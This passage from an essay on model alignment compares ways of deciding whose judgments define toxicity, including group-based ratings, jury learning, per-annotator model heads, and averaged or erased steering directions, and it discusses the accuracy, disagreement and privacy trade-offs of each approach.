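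A linear edit also can't implement most of a policy, even if annotators apply every exception in it correctly. Röttger and colleagues note that the Facebook moderator guidelines a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. A fixed direction consists of a few thousand numbers and, when it acts on the last layer, penalizes a quoted slur exactly as much as one aimed at a reader.

### The people a text targets

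In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a text demeans that group, because they would suffer the harm and are likely to know more about it than outsiders do. The argument is most convincing for coded insults, which most annotators on a random panel may not recognise.

Their method uses two models. One identifies the group a text may harm, and the other predicts how each annotator in that group would rate the text from 0 to 4. They trained the second model on Kumar and colleagues' comments, along with each annotator's demographics and answers to a short survey about online experiences. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.88 for a model given only the text. Predictions of the targeted group's average rating improved by 22%.

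Giving the decision to a group doesn't settle what to do when its members disagree, and they disagree a lot. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a language model's replies to prompts about gender. Agreement on toxicity within each group (alpha) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Members of a targeted group can also be more lenient than outsiders, as Goyal and colleagues' African American annotators sometimes were.

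It may also be unclear whose judgment to ask for. A threat against one person may target no group, and an argument between religious and gay commenters may offend both groups. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's method uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict which groups a text targets, so its errors affect whose judgments are used.

### A chosen jury

Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose whose judgments count. They also used Kumar and colleagues' data, and combined a language model with the kind of recommender system that predicts which films a person will like. For a new comment, the combined model predicts the rating each annotator in the dataset would give. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four racial groups. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each and reports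 the median of those averages.

For yes-or-no labels, each jury instead decides by majority, and repeating the draw shows how much the verdict depends on who is selected. Suppose 44% of a large pool would call the great-story comment toxic. About 24% of 12-person juries drawn from that pool would have a toxic majority and 21% would tie, so the median jury would not call the comment toxic.

The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. The standard classifier did much worse for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), and the jury model nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62). Most of the improvement came from information about the individual annotator, since a version given only the annotator's groups was still off by 0.81.

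Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's average panel. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, but the experiment doesn't show whether the new classifications were better.

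A jury makes the choice of judges explicit, and the developer can revise it without collecting new labels. It also gives great power to whoever assigns the seats. None of the 18 moderators who assigned them was over 34, and 12 were White. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn that people may choose jurors who confirm their own opinions. The comparison with a real jury is loose, because the jurors never see the comment or discuss it. If the model's predictions are wrong in the same way for most members of a group, drawing more juries won't correct the error.

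### Each user's own standard

If every user had a separate edit, nobody would be outvoted. Kumar and colleagues' results favour this approach, since a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy far more than one for each demographic group. Describing the desired viewpoint in a prompt would be simpler than editing the model but may not be enough. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models and found no evidence that prompts could steer them away from their social biases.

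A user's tolerance for offensive text is a poor guide to the harm it will do when other people read it. Someone who has a model write insults about a colleague isn't the person the insults will hurt. Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, warns that users could use personal standards to remove safety limits or surround themselves with text that confirms their prejudices. A personal standard is easiest to defend for text that only the user will read, such as blunt feedback on a draft.

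### Computing separate directions

Davani and colleagues modelled annotators separately by training BERT with a shared body and a final layer, or head, for each annotator. Training on a post adjusts the shared body and the heads of the people who labelled that post. They tested this design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech.

The heads' combined vote on each post predicted the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels did (59.5 against 57.3 on F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed hate speech against false alarms). Separate models for each annotator scored only 53.5, probably because each one learned from a single person's labels. Results on emotion labels were mixed, partly because many annotators contributed too few.

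A head is a list of weights, so it can serve as its annotator's direction. But an edit's directions must lie in the existing hidden states of the model being edited, so the developer can't retrain a shared body to suit the annotators. Each probe therefore learns from only one person's labels, as in the weakest design in this experiment. Civil Comments has nearly 1,800 judgments per annotator on average, which may be enough for a rough direction. Most of Kumar and colleagues' annotators rated only 20 comments, far too few to determine a direction with 1,024 numbers.

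Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one head per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) pursues the idea of grouping by agreement. This suits disputed comments better than grouping by demographics, because demographics barely predict individual votes.

A jury can define an edit too, if its predicted votes replace the original labels. Because the covariance is linear in the votes, a jury with fixed seats and soft labels gives a weighted sum of vectors:

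$$c_{\text{jury}} = \sum_g s_g\, c_g$$

Here $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of the seats, and $c_g$ is the covariance between the hidden states and that group's average labels. The developer can reassign seats by changing the weights $s_g$, without retraining anything.

Gordon and colleagues also describe conditional juries, which give more seats to women when a comment is about women, for instance. The weights then depend on the comment $x$, and the vector becomes

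$$c_{\text{jury}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[(h-\mu)\sum_g s_g(x)\, z_g(x)\Big]$$

where $z_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ that would call $x$ toxic. In general, no fixed mixture of the groups' vectors gives this result, so the developer has to go back to the labels. This is one reason to keep disaggregated labels after computing an edit.

### Averaging directions and erasing them

In the earlier example of two groups, the first number in each vector represents hostility and the second represents AAE. Group A's vector is $(1,1)$ and Group B's is $(2,0)$, because only A objects to AAE. Their average, $(1.5, 0.5)$, pushes a third as hard against AAE as against hostility. It lies 18 degrees from pure hostility, a compromise between A's 45 degrees and B's 0.

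A developer might instead try to satisfy both groups by erasing both directions:

$$h' = (I - QQ^\top)\,h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the groups' directions. The table shows how different erasures affect two texts, with the hostility number first.

| What the edit erases | Friendly text in AAE, originally (0, 1) | Hostile text in standard English, originally (1, 0) |
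|---|---|---|
| B's direction | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A's direction | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| The average direction | (−0.3, 0.9) | (0.1, −0.3) |
| Both directions | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Erasing both directions removes AAE completely, although A's edit alone would leave half of it and B's alone would leave all of it. This happens because the edit removes every combination of the two vectors, and A's vector minus half of B's is $(0,1)$, which is AAE alone. Erasing several groups' directions therefore also erases the differences between those directions, including whatever the groups disagree about.

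Chance differences add to the damage, because two random halves of the same group would produce slightly different directions, and erasing both would also remove the meaningless difference between them. Civil Comments has 8,899 annotators and GPT-2 medium's hidden state has 1,024 numbers, so erasing every annotator's direction could leave nothing of the hidden state.

Combining the labels first removes less. If a comment counts as toxic whenever either group objects, the only direction in the example is A's, so the edit removes one dimension instead of two.

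A seemingly routine step, scaling the vectors before averaging them, can also change how much each group counts. If the developer scales both vectors to length 1, the angle from pure hostility rises from 18 to 22.5 degrees, because A's vector is shorter and scaling increases its share.

### Training on different groups' ratings

The most direct evidence that the choice of raters changes a model comes from fine-tuning, not from probe-derived edits. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models separately on women's ratings and on an equal number of men's ratings. The versions trained on women's ratings produced about 3.5 percentage points less toxic text on average. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points, as did training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'.

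The gap appeared across models, but all seven learned from the same people's ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that a new sample of women and men would produce the same gap. Training on ratings from random halves of the participants would have shown how large a gap to expect by chance. The result also depends on how GPT-4o-mini, which scored the outputs, rates toxicity.

How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on all ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on the majority vote lowered it by 0.158. Keeping every rating provides more training examples, but that probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because averaging the ratings for each reply leaves only one example per reply and still lowered toxicity by 0.229. Averaging can therefore make training more effective, but lower toxicity scores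 don't show that the model represents minority views better.

### Steering for several values

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 31 values, including benevolence, tradition, fairness and toxicity, and does not average them. Each direction comes from pairs of texts that describe the same situation with opposite attitudes. For each question, a classifier picks the six most relevant values. A steered model then writes one comment for each of the six, and another model can combine the comments into a single answer.

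For all seven models tested, the combined answers to health-related dilemmas covered more of the expected values than the unmodified models' answers did. For LLaMA2-7B, coverage rose from 20.8% to 35.9%. But prompting the model to adopt different personas worked better on both Qwen models (44.3% against 36.5% on the smaller one). Picking relevant values contributed little to coverage, since a fixed set of ten values did almost as well on four of six models and slightly better on the other two.

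Human judges also preferred VISPA's answers more often in a blind comparison on 100 dilemmas, but there were only two judges, both members of the research team.

VISPA represents named values, not identifiable people. A language model wrote the contrasting texts, so the direction for "benevolence" reflects that model's idea of benevolence. Presenting several views also works better for a dilemma than for a disputed word, since a model about to write a slur must either write it or not.

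### One vector or a vector for each user

Diaconescu tested personal edits on Llama-3.1-8B using PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds rate chatbot replies. The population vector is the difference of means between preferred and rejected replies in 200 pairs from many users. Diaconescu computed four more directions from the pairs that differed in toxicity, identity attacks, profanity or threats. Each user's vector is a weighted sum of these four:

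$$v^{(u)} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} w^{(u)}_j\, v_j$$

One version takes the replies the user disliked and sets the weights according to how toxic, profane or threatening they were. The other learns the weights from 26,762 choices between replies.

The thesis measures success in two ways. One is how far the model's reply is from the user's preferred reply on Perspective API's scores for toxicity, profanity and identity attacks. The other is how often steering raised the probability of the preferred reply more than that of the rejected one; guessing would give 50%. The strength of the edit varied between measurements.

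| Edit | Reduction in distance | Preferred reply gained more |
|---|---|---|
| One population vector | 24% to 31% | 54.3% |
| Weights learned from choices | 15% to 20% | 55.3% |
| Weights from disliked replies | 14% to 16% | 59.9% |

The population vector brought replies closer to the preferred toxicity scores, while the personal vectors more often favoured the reply each user preferred. But the second measure covers only 197 cases, and the best personal method beat the population vector by just 11 of them. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The lower two percentages are also not clearly better than guessing.

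The reductions in distance need similar caution. Only the population vector's 24% reduction remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The thesis's summary attributes the 24–31% reductions to the hardest kinds of prompt, but the results give these figures for all 100 prompts. The distances were small to begin with, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also depend on Perspective API, so Jigsaw's annotators still influence what counts as a good personal edit.

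The personal edits also leave little room for individual differences. All users share the same four directions, and the weights from disliked replies can't be negative and always add up to 1. A user who likes swearing can therefore get a smaller weight for profanity but can't reverse that part of the edit. The learned weights can be negative, but Diaconescu fitted them to the complete record of choices, apparently including those used for testing, which would make the weights look better than they are.

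A population vector can move a model's replies further from what an individual user wants. In one example, a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred a reply with a toxicity score of 0.163. The unedited model's reply scored 0.118. After the edit, the model hedged and its reply scored 0.047.

### Dissenters, exposure and privacy

Methods that model individual annotators tend to be least accurate for the people a majority vote already overrules. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, including versions of Davani and colleagues' design, on 46 English datasets and found that predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed with others more often. If predictions typically miss by 20 points on a 100-point scale for an annotator with average disagreement, the measured effect implies a miss of about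 25 points for one whose disagreement is one standard deviation higher.

Some of these annotators may have been careless, which would also make them hard to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest writing clearer guidelines to increase agreement, which would help if annotators disagree because they are confused. If they disagree because their values differ, the guidelines would settle the dispute without making anyone's view easier to predict.

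Asking real people for their judgments avoids prediction errors but exposes them to abusive text. Goyal and colleagues' LGBTQ annotators gave 42,500 labels to comments mentioning LGBTQ people, and some of those comments were presumably hostile. If targeted groups judge every text about themselves, they have to read more of this material than anyone else. Predicting their votes would reduce the burden, but the predictions would be least reliable for members who disagree with the rest of their group.

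A group's direction has the same problem as the majority's, on a smaller scale. It averages the members' views, so people who disagree with their own group have little influence. Gordon and colleagues try to limit this by predicting individuals' votes and showing where each juror falls among the other members of the group. A single steering vector for "women" or "Black annotators" doesn't contain this information about individuals.

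These methods conflict with privacy because they work best with detailed information about each person. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that survey answers about online experiences improved predictions as much as demographic details did, and such questions are less intrusive than asking about sexual orientation. But fewer than 9% of the combinations of survey answers and demographics in their data belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers usually singles out one person, even without names.

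A model may predict people's judgments almost as well when they withhold some of their data. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not find that predictions were significantly worse for annotators who had labelled fewer texts, though they didn't test what happens when someone's data is removed.

Davani and colleagues warn that a separate head for each annotator models that person's biases, which is risky when there are few annotators or the subject is hate speech. The heads also reveal who usually disagrees with the majority, and a developer who wants better scores on majority labels could give those people less weight. An edit direction built from one person's judgments also records what that person finds offensive, which averaging thousands of people's votes would hide.
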